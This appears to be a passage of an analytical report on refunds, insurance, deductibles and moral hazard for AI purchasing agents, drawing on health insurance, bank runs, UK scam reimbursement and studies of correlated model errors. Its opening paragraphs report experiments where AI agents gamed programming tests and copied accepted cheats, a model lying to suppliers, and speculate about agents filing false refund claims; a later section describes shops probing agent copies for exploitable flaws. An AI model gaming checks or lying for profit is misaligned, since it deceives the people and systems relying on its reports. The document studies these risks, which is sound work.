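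Only 7% of agents cheated when they worked alone. In teams, agents could read a record of their teammates' earlier submissions. Of those who saw a cheat that the system had accepted, 94% cheated, compared with 4% of those who saw only honest work. Among agents with no example to copy, 30 of 68 cheated when given a sentence explaining that the system accepted code that passed the visible tests, compared with 4 of 68 without it.

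Rejecting cheats later only partly deterred copying. When the record showed that an audit had reversed the acceptance and penalized the cheater, copying fell from 96% to 68%. In another experiment, an AI reviewer approved 1 of 172 cheats, but 59 of the 172 agents that then saw the cheats still cheated. A warning from an honest teammate worked much better if it came before the system had accepted anything. After a warning, 20% of agents cheated when the record did not show whether the system had accepted the cheat, and 82% cheated when it showed that the system had.

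A refund paid on a false claim resembles an accepted cheat, so a shared log of successful claims might teach other agents to lie. This is a guess, because Vaid studied programming and the agents had no money at stake. The habit also carried over poorly between agents. Agents that had seen an accepted cheat cheated on a new problem in the same conversation at a rate of 70%, compared with 32% for agents that had seen an empty record. When a fresh agent took over with only the first agent's notes, the rate was 39%.

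Models differed greatly. Claude Opus 5.5 saw a cheat accepted in 84 cases and reported the faulty test every time, but it lied to suppliers on Vending-Bench. A model that follows an explicit rule about tests may still behave badly when its only goal is to make money.

### Whether exploitation rewards coherence

Someone who falsely tells a shop that a parcel never arrived can't later review the product or ask for a spare part without contradicting themselves. Suppose a claim depends on five separate statements, and one contradiction ruins it. An agent with a 10% chance of slipping up on each statement succeeds 59% of the time, while one with a 1% chance succeeds 95% of the time. If the order is worth 60 dollars and an automated claim costs 10.10 dollars, the careless agent makes an average of 25 dollars per claim and the careful one makes 47 dollars.

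If owners copy the agents that earn the most, careful planning and lying will both spread. Refunds cover honest agents' mistakes, so those mistakes cost them nothing. The safety net would then still reward consistency, but mainly in agents that use that consistency to exploit the net. Similarly, losing the ability to make vitamin C may have led selection to favor animals that were good at finding fruit.

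However, the ticket agent could lie flawlessly about every swap, get each dollar back and still have circular preferences. Exploitation therefore rewards the consistency that a claim requires, such as keeping a story straight, but it may not reward coherent preferences.

Exploiting protection may also take little planning once someone has found a working method. A company doesn't need to understand deposit insurance to join a network that splits its deposits. An agent that reads about a successful claim in a shared log could file a similar one without working out why the first succeeded. Selection for planning would then act mostly on the agents that discover new methods.

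One might reply that honest agents face no such pressure, because an agent that never files false claims gains nothing from being good at filing them. Two agents can have the same refund rights and the same ability to plan, and differ only in whether they are willing to lie. GPT-6 Astra earned the most on Vending-Bench without lying, which supports this reply. A developer can also train an agent directly to stay honest even when lying would be profitable.

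That reply works for an individual agent but not necessarily for a market. Suppose a shop sells 1,000 pairs of headphones and refunds 20 buyers who lie about missing parcels. It has to raise the price from 60 dollars to about 61.20 to bring in the same revenue. Honest buyers pay the extra 1.20 dollars, while each successful liar gets free headphones. The honest agents are still as honest as before, but an owner who compares agents only by what they cost to run will prefer the liar.

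This advantage depends on how often false claims succeed. With automated filing, a false claim on a 60-dollar order is no longer worth filing once its chance of success falls below about 17%. Better evidence rules could push the chance of success below that level without taking refunds away from honest buyers, as long as the rules still accept claims from people whose cards really were stolen.

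## Coinsurance, deductibles and caps

An insurer can leave part of each loss with the policyholder, which makes all claims less valuable instead of making false ones harder to win. This gives honest policyholders a reason to avoid mistakes too. With a deductible, they pay for the loss up to a set amount. With coinsurance, they pay a fixed share of it, and with a cap, they pay everything above a limit.

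The table shows what the owner of an AI purchasing agent would pay after a mistake.

| Loss | $50 deductible | 20% coinsurance | $1,000 cap |
|---|---|---|---|
| $10 | $10 | $2 | $0 |
| $100 | $50 | $20 | $0 |
| $10,000 | $50 | $2,000 | $9,000 |

### Which mistakes still cost the owner money

With a 100-dollar deductible, the owner pays the full cost of a 10-dollar mistake, and pays 100 dollars whether a mistake costs 100 dollars or 10,000. With a cap on coverage, the owner pays nothing for everyday mistakes and most of the bill for a disaster. With coinsurance, the owner pays a fixed percentage of the cost of every mistake.

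Suppose that in one year the agent makes 1,000 mistakes of 10 dollars, 100 mistakes of 100 dollars and one of 10,000 dollars. Each kind costs 10,000 dollars in total, and the owner could eliminate any one kind for 3,000 dollars. An uninsured owner would eliminate all three. An owner with the deductible would eliminate the small and medium mistakes, which would cost the owner 10,000 and 5,000 dollars, but not the large one, which would cost the owner only 50. An owner with the cap would eliminate only the large one. An owner with 20% coinsurance would eliminate none, because each kind would cost the owner only 2,000 dollars. Eliminating them would be worthwhile only if the owner's share exceeded 30%.

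The ticket agent with circular preferences loses one dollar per swap. Its owner bears the whole loss under a 50-dollar deductible on each claim, 20 cents per swap under coinsurance, and nothing under the cap. A deductible on each claim is therefore the best of the three for exposing incoherence that loses money slowly. If the deductible applies once a year instead, the owner pays for the first 50 swaps each year and the insurance covers the rest.

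A deductible also discourages small false claims. In the earlier example, automated false claims were profitable on any order above $20.20. A $50 deductible raises that threshold to $70.20 and 20% coinsurance raises it to $25.25, while the cap makes no difference. But with the deductible, nobody files a claim for a $10 mistake, so the insurer never learns how often such mistakes happen.

### The RAND Health Insurance Experiment

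The best evidence on how coinsurance changes behavior comes from health care. *The Health Insurance Experiment* (Brook, Keeler and colleagues, 2006) summarizes a randomized experiment that RAND, a US research institute, ran between 1971 and 1982. RAND assigned 2,750 families at six sites to different insurance plans for three to five years. Some families got free care, and others paid 25%, 50% or 95% of their medical bills. No family had to pay more than 1,000 dollars a year, or 5% to 15% of its income if that was less, so the 95% plan worked much like one with a large deductible.

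Families that paid 25% of their bills spent 20% less on care than those with free care, and families that paid 95% spent about 30% less, so most of the reduction came from charging anything at all. Families spent less because they used fewer services, not because they found lower prices. Mostly, they decided not to see a doctor, and when they did see one, their treatment cost only modestly less.

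People who shared the cost of their care cut useful care about as much as useless care, by roughly a third. In a given year, 28% of adults with free care sought help for acute conditions that doctors can treat very effectively, compared with 19% of those who shared the cost. For conditions where treatment rarely helps, the figures were 11% and 7%. Cost sharing did not harm the average participant's health, but the poorest and sickest 6% did better with free care on 4 of the 30 conditions measured. Among them, free care improved the control of high blood pressure enough to cut projected deaths among people with that condition by about 10%.

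Sharing costs didn't lead people to take better care of themselves either. Rates of smoking and obesity stayed the same. Perhaps illness, like a car crash, is unpleasant enough that people try to avoid it even when someone else pays.

Users who had to pay part of the cost of an AI agent's errors might behave like the patients in RAND's health insurance experiment. Most users can't tell which orders are risky, so they might delegate fewer purchases of every kind, which would reduce their losses without improving the agent.

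### The run on Northern Rock

Until October 2007, British deposit insurance covered all of the first £2,000 a saver had in a bank and 90% of the next £33,000. Someone with £20,000 in a failed bank could therefore lose up to £1,800, which in theory gave them a reason to choose a bank carefully.

On the evening of September 13, 2007, the BBC reported that the mortgage lender Northern Rock had received emergency support from the Bank of England. Long queues formed outside its branches the next day, in what the Treasury Committee's *Fifth Report* calls the first British bank run since Victorian times. According to NIESR's *Northern Rock*, depositors "sensibly concluded" that their savings were at greater risk there than elsewhere, and the run ended only when the government guaranteed their deposits. Professional lenders had started to withdraw earlier, out of public view, as GlobalCapital's *Old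 Money* recounts, and their withdrawal drove the bank to ask for help.

The uncovered 10% was enough to make savers run but probably too little to make them monitor the bank. If the saver valued the time spent queueing at £50, queueing was worthwhile once the chance of losing £1,800 exceeded about 3%. Working out beforehand that Northern Rock depended too heavily on short-term borrowing would have taken far more time and some expertise.

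Full coverage alone might not have prevented the run, because savers also faced a delay. Mayes and Wood, in *Lessons from the Northern Rock*, reject the idea that depositors will be satisfied to get their money within a few weeks or months. *Shattered on the Rock?* (2009) recommends fully insuring deposits up to whatever limit the government chooses and paying them out without significant delay. By then Britain had abolished coinsurance, and from October 1, 2007 it covered the first £35,000 in full.

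Coinsurance is more dangerous in banking than in AI shopping because it can help start a bank run, whereas users who abandon an unreliable shopping agent don't make it less reliable for everyone else.

### Reimbursing scam victims in Britain

Britain combines a deductible, a cap and a test of carelessness in its rules for reimbursing victims of authorised push payment scams, in which a fraudster tricks someone into making a bank transfer. Since October 7, 2024, banks and other payment firms have had to reimburse most victims, and the sending and receiving firms split the cost equally.

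The Payment Systems Regulator's *Fighting authorised push payment scams* (2023) lets the sending firm deduct an "excess", the British term for a deductible, of up to £100 per reimbursement claim, citing moral hazard. The regulator had also considered a percentage excess. Vixio's *Regulator proposes "gross negligence" criteria, consults on excess, top reimbursement* reports that the regulator thought a fixed excess would exclude small frauds, while a percentage would matter more for large ones. The regulator's *Faster Payments APP scams reimbursement requirement* (2024) capped reimbursement at £85,000 per claim.

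A firm can also refuse to reimburse a customer who, through gross negligence, fails to meet any of these standards:

- Take account of specific warnings that a payment is probably a scam.
- Report a suspected scam promptly.
- Answer reasonable requests for information.
- Agree to a police report if the firm asks for one.

The firm has to prove the negligence, and it cannot apply this exception or the excess to vulnerable customers. Only the first standard concerns what customers do before they pay.

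Frontier Economics' *Independent evaluation of APP scam policies* (2026), commissioned by the Payment Systems Regulator, found no evidence that customers had become careless. Many firms had predicted that they would, according to the regulator's *Fighting authorised push payment fraud* (2023). In the first year of the rules, scams were worth about 21% less than in 2023, a fall of £73 million a year. Firms rejected about 3% of claims for lack of caution, and claims they rejected as false made up 0.5% of the total value.

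This is weak evidence against moral hazard. In January 2025, only 24% of consumers knew the policy existed, and people who don't know they are protected can't become less careful because of it. Firms also said the standard of caution was hard to use even when they thought a customer had been careless, so a low rejection rate doesn't prove that customers were careful.

The evidence that the rules changed firms' behavior is stronger. The new rules made the firms that hold fraudsters' accounts, and so receive the scam payments, liable for half of each reimbursable loss. The five firms with the highest rates of incoming scam money cut those rates by 52% to 94%, while the five with the lowest cut theirs by at most 23%. Some of the worst firms would probably have improved anyway, because an unusually bad period tends to precede a better one. But firms told the evaluators that the reimbursement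 rules were an important reason for their new fraud controls.

Some of the fraud may have moved to international payments, which the rules don't cover. Losses to international scams rose from £21 million in 2023 to £60 million in 2025. UK Finance, the banks' trade body, objects that the evaluation undercounts romance and investment scams, which victims often report late. Its own figures, in Business Quarter's *UK payment fraud losses reach £659.5m* (2026), show losses to authorised scams rising 22% in the first half of 2026. These figures include international payments and larger companies, and date scams by when firms closed the claims, so they don't directly contradict the evaluation, but they make it less certain that the decline has lasted.

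The parts of the loss left to victims seem to have mattered less. In the first year, the cap affected only 108 claims at the firms studied, or 0.07% of those that qualified for reimbursement. The excess has survived, although some firms had warned that competition would eliminate it. Frontier Economics found that firms that had signed an earlier voluntary reimbursement code applied the excess to 53% of claims, while other firms applied it to 93%.

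### Experience rating

With experience rating, an insurer bases a customer's future premiums on past claims, as when a driver's premium rises after a crash. The insurer doesn't need to see how careful the customer is, because carelessness eventually leads to claims.

Claims also depend on luck, so insurers usually give a customer's own record only partial weight and rely on the average for similar customers for the rest. A standard formula for the weight is

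*z* = *n*/(*n* + *k*)

where *n* is the number of purchases on record and *k* measures the role of luck relative to real differences between customers. Suppose half of all AI agents make one 400-dollar error per 1,000 purchases and the other half make two. The variance due to luck is then about 0.0015 per purchase, and the variance between agents is 0.00000025. Dividing the first by the second gives a *k* of about 6,000.

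| | Purchases a year | Weight on own record | Premium increase after one more $400 error |
|---|---|---|---|
| One user | 50 | 0.8% | $3 |
| The agent's developer | 1,000,000 | 99.4% | $398 |

Experience rating therefore gives a user almost no reason to avoid errors, but makes the developer pay for nearly all of them a year later. In the earlier example, a developer could prevent 1,000 errors a year for 100,000 dollars but didn't, because the errors lost it too few customers. With experience-rated insurance, those errors would add about 398,000 dollars to its next premium, so it would prevent them. Users could keep a small deductible, since only they can clarify a vague request, for example by adding the word "Friday".

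The method has weaknesses. A developer can lower its premium by making claims difficult to file. If it replaces its model every few months, last year's claims are about an agent nobody uses anymore. Past claims also don't reflect the risk of a rare disaster until one happens. Finally, someone has to make the developer pay the premium. American Express could do this for the agent errors it has promised to cover.

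### Insurance for AI developers and their agents

Trout (2025), in *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?*, argues that insurance reduces harm only if the insurer's efforts to reduce risk outweigh the moral hazard. A company may take too little care even without insurance, because it couldn't pay for the damage, expects a bailout or is racing its competitors. Insurance reduces care further, but the insurer can counter this with deductibles, individually priced premiums, monitoring and safety conditions.

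Trout finds less room for improvement with small losses and faulty products, because market forces already add to the pressure from legal liability. Those forces may be weaker when a purchasing agent buys the wrong concert tickets, because customers can punish a faulty product only if they can recognize it, and each user sees very few of the agent's errors. Trout counts this kind of information gap among the problems that insurance might correct.

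For frontier AI, Trout proposes requiring a few major developers to insure against catastrophes, preferably through one specialized mutual, an insurer owned by its policyholders. Each developer would then have a reason to monitor the others, as the Indiana banks did when they were liable for one another's debts. The proposal bars "pure captives", insurers owned by the company they insure, because that company would in effect be insuring itself. Trout works for the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company (AIUC), an AI insurer that did not fund the research but could profit from the insurance requirement.

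According to Fortune (2025), AIUC combines a safety standard, audits and insurance, and bases its prices on how safe a system is. Its auditors try to make agents leak data or invent facts. In February 2026, it insured agents from the voice-AI company ElevenLabs against data leaks and financial losses caused by false output (TBPN Digest, *AIUC launches the world's first AI insurance policy with ElevenLabs*, 2026). A rival policy from Armilla, backed by underwriters at Lloyd's of London, covers damages and legal costs when an AI system fails to perform as intended (Coverager, *Armilla launches AI Liability Insurance*).

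Other coverage is narrower. The insurer HSB launched a policy for small businesses in March 2026. Agent Insured (2026) describes it as covering bodily injury, property damage and advertising injury, so it probably wouldn't pay for the wrong tickets. Klaimee, a startup that sells insurance for AI agents, says exclusions for AI are becoming the default in US general liability policies. Even where a policy applies, a business may blame the developer while the developer blames how the business set up the agent, according to Insurance Business' *Insurers face hidden AI liability as agent risks multiply*.

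With so few past claims, insurers have to rely heavily on audits for now. An audit can find a fault before it costs anyone money, but only if the auditors think to test for it, whereas claims reveal faults nobody anticipated. Agent Insured lists claims history among the factors insurers consider, so experience rating may become more important as claims accumulate.

### Learning from errors without paying for them

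A refunded error can still leave a record that helps the developer fix the agent, like the ticket agent's ledger. Suppose the buyer of the Saturday tickets gets a refund and selects "wrong date" as the reason. The payment company sends the developer the buyer's request, the order and the reason. The developer discovers that the agent misread the venue's calendar, adds the case to its tests and penalizes similar errors when training the next version.

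Such reports can replace the information a loss provides, and may improve on it, because they describe what went wrong, while a missing 400 dollars shows only that something did. They can also include errors that cost nothing, such as a wrong date that the buyer noticed before approving the order.

Removing penalties can even lead people to report more errors. Since 1976, American pilots have been able to send confidential reports of safety problems to NASA, and those who promptly report an unintentional violation can usually avoid a penalty. By the same logic, experience rating could discourage developers from reporting errors, because each report might raise their premiums.

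Reports still do not give anyone a motive to act on them, and the British scam rules show how much a motive can matter. In October 2023, a year before reimbursement became compulsory, the regulator began publishing data on how well the largest banking groups handled scams. Frontier Economics found that firms used the data mainly to compare themselves with others, and that publication had little direct effect on most firms' fraud prevention. There was also no clear evidence that poor performers lost more customers. Reimbursement got more attention because, as many firms explained, the losses appeared immediately in their accounts. Detailed reports of individual errors might prompt more action, since the published figures came out late and didn't identify what a firm needed to fix.

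Reports can partly make up for a weak motive by making repairs cheaper. If they halved the developer's cost of prevention in the earlier example to 50,000 dollars a year, the developer would prevent the errors when users bore the losses, because losing customers would cost it 60,000 dollars. When users got refunds, it would prevent the errors only if prevention cost less than 12,000 dollars.

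## Whether lessons from human consumers apply to fleets of identical AI agents

When a developer learns what went wrong with one purchase, it can correct its agent for every user. No regulator can do that for human shoppers, yet a common-sense argument for protecting AI agents treats the two alike:

- Refunds, chargebacks and similar rules have protected human shoppers for decades.
- Markets have kept working.
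- Most people have remained careful enough.
- It is therefore safe to protect naive AI agents in the same way.

The argument assumes that whatever made protection safe for people also holds for AI agents. Human shoppers differ from one another, but many AI agents belong to a fleet, a set of running copies of one model that its developer updates centrally.

The comparison with human consumers also overstates how much protection people have had. Someone who buys concert tickets for the wrong day usually bears the loss. Decades of experience with chargebacks are therefore weak evidence about the effects of a promise to cover every such mistake.

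### Why protected people stay careful

People who get a refund for the wrong concert tickets still lose time and miss the concert, and they may feel foolish explaining the mistake to the seller. An AI agent, as far as anyone knows, feels no embarrassment, and it can file a claim with almost no effort. Its owner still misses the concert but didn't choose the tickets. How carefully the agent checks an order depends mainly on its training and instructions.

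Carelessness can also spread much faster through a fleet than through a human population, because an update that removes a check removes it from every copy on the same day. If refunds make one person in ten careless, the other nine still compare prices and avoid bad sellers.

In the earlier example of two shops, about 90% of customers compared prices, and the average price was about 10 dollars. Suppose half of all customers use the same agent, and an update meant to save computation stops it from comparing prices. The share who compare falls to 45%. If the other customers keep their habits, the average price rises to 55 dollars, and people who never used the agent pay more too.

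### One report can correct every copy

A fleet has a large advantage over a single shopper in finding rare faults. Suppose a flaw affects one purchase in a million. A person who makes 50 purchases a year would encounter it about once in 20,000 years, but a million agents buying at the same rate would encounter it about once a week. The developer could therefore learn about a mistake that no shopper could learn to avoid from experience.

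Hadfield and Koh (2025), in *An Economy of AI Agents*, note that a firm can duplicate an improvement across all its agents. What a person learns from a mistake mostly helps that person, and it fades, as it did for the credit card holders who paid fees. A model doesn't forget a correction between updates, because its weights stay fixed.

Refunds could even help a fleet improve. An owner who can claim back 400 dollars has a reason to describe exactly what went wrong, and might not bother to report the mistake otherwise. In this respect, protection may be safer for AI agents than for people. But the fleet will improve only if the claims reach the developer and the developer has a motive to act on them.

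Fixed training also has drawbacks. A copy that makes a mistake will probably repeat it unless it keeps notes or the developer updates the model. The update may also change other behavior. *LLM Consumer Behavior Theory* (2026) cites evidence that updating a model can substantially shift the market shares of the products it buys, so an owner's agent may choose different products after an update.

### One flaw can be used against every copy

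Swindlers also benefit from scale. Bales pointed out that a swindler has to know an agent's preferences to exploit it, which is difficult with a stranger. With a fleet of identical agents, the swindler can subscribe to the same service and experiment on a copy until something works.

Suppose a shop spends 5,000 dollars on such experiments and finds a product description that makes the agent overpay by 20 dollars. The shop would never recover that money from one shopper, but it would from a fleet of identical agents after 250 sales. If it sells to 2,000 of these agents a day, it breaks even in three hours and then makes an extra 40,000 dollars a day until the developer fixes the flaw.

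As with the ticket agent's money pump, a refund from a bank can let the shop keep using the trick for longer, but making the shop return the money removes its reason to look for the flaw.

Copies of a model are more predictable than people, though not perfectly so. In *Strategic Algorithmic Monoculture*, Ballestero, Hosseini and colleagues (2026) asked 16 models to name things such as a city, a color or a flower, and put each question to each model 50 times. With no incentive to match, two copies of the same model gave the same answer 58% of the time on average, compared with 37% for two different models and 14% for two people. When told they would be rewarded for giving different answers, copies still matched 27% of the time, compared with 4% for people.

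Naming a flower is very different from paying for headphones, but someone who has watched one copy of an AI agent can probably predict another copy's behavior more often than a con artist can predict the next customer's.

### When errors do not average out

Markets can tolerate mistakes partly because people make different ones. Suppose 1,000 shoppers each misjudge the value of a pair of headphones by about 10 dollars, some too high and some too low. If their errors are independent, the average valuation is typically off by only about 30 cents. If they all use the same agent, and it overvalues the headphones by 10 dollars, the average is 10 dollars too high and shops can charge more.

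Hadfield and Koh write that AI shoppers' mistakes would not distort prices if each consumer had little effect on the price and the mistakes were independent and averaged out to zero. They question that independence, because copies of the same agent may make correlated mistakes that do not average out. Shared errors don't always harm buyers, though. In a 2024 model by Dai and Koh that the chapter describes, distorted AI purchases can lower prices enough to leave consumers better off overall.

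Independence also determines whether anyone can afford to pay for the refunds. Let σ² be the variance of one agent's yearly loss, and let *c* be the correlation between any two agents' losses. The variance of the total loss of *N* agents is the sum of *N* variances of σ² and *N*(*N* − 1) covariances of *c*σ². Dividing by *N*² gives the variance of the average loss:

σ² × (1/*N* + (1 − 1/*N*)*c*)

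As the fleet grows, the 1/*N* term shrinks toward zero, but the rest approaches *c*. The table gives the standard deviation of the average loss as a percentage of that of a single agent's loss.

| Correlation (*c*) | 100 agents | 10,000 agents | 1,000,000 agents |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10% | 1% | 0.1% |
| 0.01 | 14% | 10% | 10% |
| 0.1 | 33% | 32% | 32% |
| 0.4 | 64% | 63% | 63% |

With a correlation of 0.1, an insurer that grows from 100 agents to a million reduces its risk per agent by almost nothing.

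Suppose each of a million agents has a 1% chance a year of losing $400. If the losses are independent, the number of agents that lose money in a given year will almost always be between 9,700 and 10,300, so an insurer that sets aside a little over $4 million can almost certainly cover the losses.

Now suppose the losses come from an occasional shared flaw. In ten years out of eleven no agent loses anything, and in the eleventh 11% of them do. Each agent's average risk is still 1% a year, and the correlation between any two agents' losses is about 0.1. The insurer pays nothing for years and then owes 44 million dollars at once. If it took the years without losses as proof that the agents were safe, it won't have the money. The state deposit insurance funds had a similar problem in the 1920s, when falling crop prices hurt many of their banks at once.

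Insurers already cover disasters that hit many customers together, such as hurricanes. *The Insurability Frontier of AI Risk* (2026) argues that shared AI models are harder to insure. A hurricane is an outside event whose strength insurers can measure, whereas a faulty model update has no outside trigger or obvious scale of severity and can affect every business that uses the model. *Underwriting the Agent Economy* (2026) describes this risk as currently low or manageable through exclusions, but predicts that this will change quickly as businesses come to depend on a few model providers. An exclusion protects the insurer but leaves the loss with the agent's owner.

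### How often models share errors

Using different models should reduce the correlation, but different models still often make the same mistakes. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared 71 models on 14,042 multiple-choice questions. When two models both answered wrongly, they chose the same wrong answer about 60% of the time, compared with 33% if they had chosen randomly among the three wrong options. Models from the same company shared more errors, and so did more accurate models.

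In a simulation, 20 firms each used a randomly chosen model to rank job applicants and interviewed the top quarter. About 20% of the applicants got no interviews. If the firms had ranked applicants independently at random, only about 0.3% would have gotten none.

Some of this agreement may be harmless, since good recruiters should often reject the same unsuitable people. *The Subjectivity of Monoculture* (2026) argues that any measure of excessive agreement depends on how one expects independent models to behave, and on which models and questions one includes. For example, two students who have never met may both fail the hardest question on an exam.

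It is also unclear whether better models will share more errors. In *A Systematic Methodology for Evaluating Failure Independence in LLM-Generated Code*, Nogueira, Pattabiraman and colleagues (2026) had 12 models write programs and found that the stronger models' failures overlapped less with those of other models. Most of the models were small or fairly old, however, and models that fail the same test may give different wrong answers.

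*When Does Combining Language Models Help?* (Chen, 2026) provides figures closer to the *c* in the formula. Among 15 recent models, the average correlation between two models' errors was 0.46 on a mix of easier tests and 0.38 on a harder one. It was somewhat higher for models from the same family. With correlations of 0.46 and 0.38, the standard deviation of the average loss in a very large pool would be 68% and 62% of a single agent's, respectively.

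Those percentages probably overstate the risk in everyday shopping, because the models all answered the same questions, while one agent in a fleet may be buying tickets and another a water filter. But average correlations can also understate the chance that all the models fail together. In a larger pool, all 67 models failed on 17 of 330 competition mathematics problems, or 5.2%, while a standard statistical model based on the pairwise correlations predicted 2.1%. None of these studies measured losses on purchases, so an insurer cannot use them to determine the value of *c* for a real fleet.

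### Few models to choose from

Human shoppers' habits vary widely, and someone can copy a friend's way of spotting fake shops without copying the friend's taste in headphones. Users of AI agents choose among a few leading models and have to take each model's strengths and weaknesses together, even if the model that reads dates most reliably is also the easiest to fool with a fake shop.

Market selection can achieve less when there are only a few models to choose from. If reliability follows a bell curve, the best of 1,000 shoppers will on average be 3.2 standard deviations above the mean, but the best of five models will be only 1.2 above. Developers try many more variants before they release a model, but they choose among them based on their own tests, not customers' losses.

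Sensible choices by individual users can reduce the variety further. *Monoculture Robust Learning* (2026) describes how Jon Kleinberg and Manish Raghavan showed in 2021 that a shared scoring rule can look best to each decision-maker but leave society worse off than noisier, independent judgments would. If every user switches to the most reliable agent, each user's agent makes fewer mistakes, but more of the remaining mistakes happen together.

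Leading models still differ in what they buy. In the experiments reported in *What Is Your AI Agent Buying?* (2025), Claude Sonnet 4, GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Flash produced very distinct market shares when choosing from the same products. This gives the market some variety to act on, but models that buy differently may still have the same weaknesses. University of St. Gallen's *AI Resilience* (2026) presents a report with Zurich Insurance Group on how seemingly independent AI systems can share weaknesses. According to Business Quarter's *Shared AI weaknesses threaten business resilience* (2026), businesses that use several providers may still face simultaneous failures because the systems often share infrastructure and data.

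Another option is to build variety into a single product. *Algorithmic Monoculture and its Critics* (2026) argues that a system combining several algorithms can perform at least as well as the separate algorithms, and often better. But taking a vote may not achieve this. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), a majority vote among 15 models was right 84.3% of the time, compared with 90.5% for the best single model. For 98.4% of the questions, at least one model was right, but the models that got a question wrong chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average.

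### Prompts, tools and memory

Real agents are probably less alike than the word "copies" suggests, because their owners give them different instructions, tools and experiences. In the experiment with evolving prompts, changing only the prompt made the same model far more or far less accurate. *Reproducible Social Structure Emerges From Free-Form Interaction Among LLM Agents* (2026) found that swapping two agents' memories changed how each behaved afterward.

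Agents can behave differently and still share a weakness. Nogueira and colleagues used three kinds of prompt, including one that asked for unconventional solutions, and found that the choice of prompt had almost no effect on whether two programs failed the same tests. When they had three programs vote on each result, programs from a single model achieved only 27% of the improvement that independent failures would have allowed, compared with 44% for programs from a mix of models. Failures overlapped most on unusual inputs, where someone seeking an exploit would probably look.

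The flower-naming experiment had a similar result. When Ballestero and colleagues gave copies of each model 50 different personas based on real participants, the copies' answers became more like those of humans but remained less varied than them. Copies matched only 12% of the time when told to list many answers and pick one at random, so a developer can get more variety by asking for it. Ballestero and colleagues also mention a 2025 study of bargaining by Alex Imas and co-authors that found no evidence that AI agents made outcomes more uniform, so the problem may not arise in every kind of transaction.

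Small differences between copies may also cancel out, leaving the shared tendency in place. *Machine Spirits* (2026) studied simulated asset markets in which AI agents predicted prices. Agents running on the same model usually made different predictions, yet for all but one model, the market formed a bubble in either every run or none. With six different models in the market, the outcome varied widely between runs.

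Differences in prompts and memory would probably lower the correlation *c* between agents' losses, but it would have to fall a great deal to make the fleet's average loss predictable. In a very large fleet, the standard deviation of the average loss is about √*c* times that of one agent's loss, so cutting *c* from 0.4 to 0.1 only halves it. Reducing it to 1% of one agent's requires a *c* of about 0.0001. Tools can do more against a known weakness. A calculator would remove most arithmetic errors from every copy, although a faulty one would give every copy the same new error.

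### Whom the protection is for

The argument from human consumers also leaves out the hardship that we protect them from. Losing 400 dollars can leave a person unable to pay the rent, and Britain's scam rules take account of this by sparing vulnerable victims the excess. An AI agent doesn't suffer such hardship itself, so the case for a refund depends on the person or organization it acts for, and two identical copies may deserve different treatment if they act for different people.

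If the owner is an ordinary person, the case for protection is about as strong as for other purchases, and it may be stronger because the owner can't inspect the agent's reasoning and may never have seen the order. A refund rule could still exclude small losses, since these rarely cause hardship.

A firm needs much less protection from ordinary mistakes than a consumer does. Suppose a retailer runs 10,000 purchasing agents, each with a 1% chance a year of losing 400 dollars. If the errors are independent, they cost the retailer about 40,000 dollars a year, give or take 10%, and it can treat them as a running cost. Refunding the losses would give it less reason to look for a better agent. If the aim is to make the developer fix the errors, charging the developer would do that without refunding the retailer.

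The retailer might reasonably want insurance against a shared flaw that costs it nothing for ten years and $440,000 in the eleventh. But other firms using the same model would file claims in the same year, so an insurer could not spread the loss among them.

An agent may also have nobody behind it, for example if it trades from a digital wallet that no identifiable person controls. Hadfield and Koh point out that no system yet exists for identifying and registering AI agents. One option they discuss is to tie each agent to a person or organization that is legally accountable for everything it does, but few legal systems hold people liable for actions they could not foresee or control. The other option is to follow the model of the corporation.

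Until such a system exists, refunding an ownerless agent would not relieve anyone's hardship, unless the agent itself can suffer. It could also keep a bad agent operating indefinitely, because the agent has no owner to repair it or switch it off, and running out of money may be the only thing that stops it.
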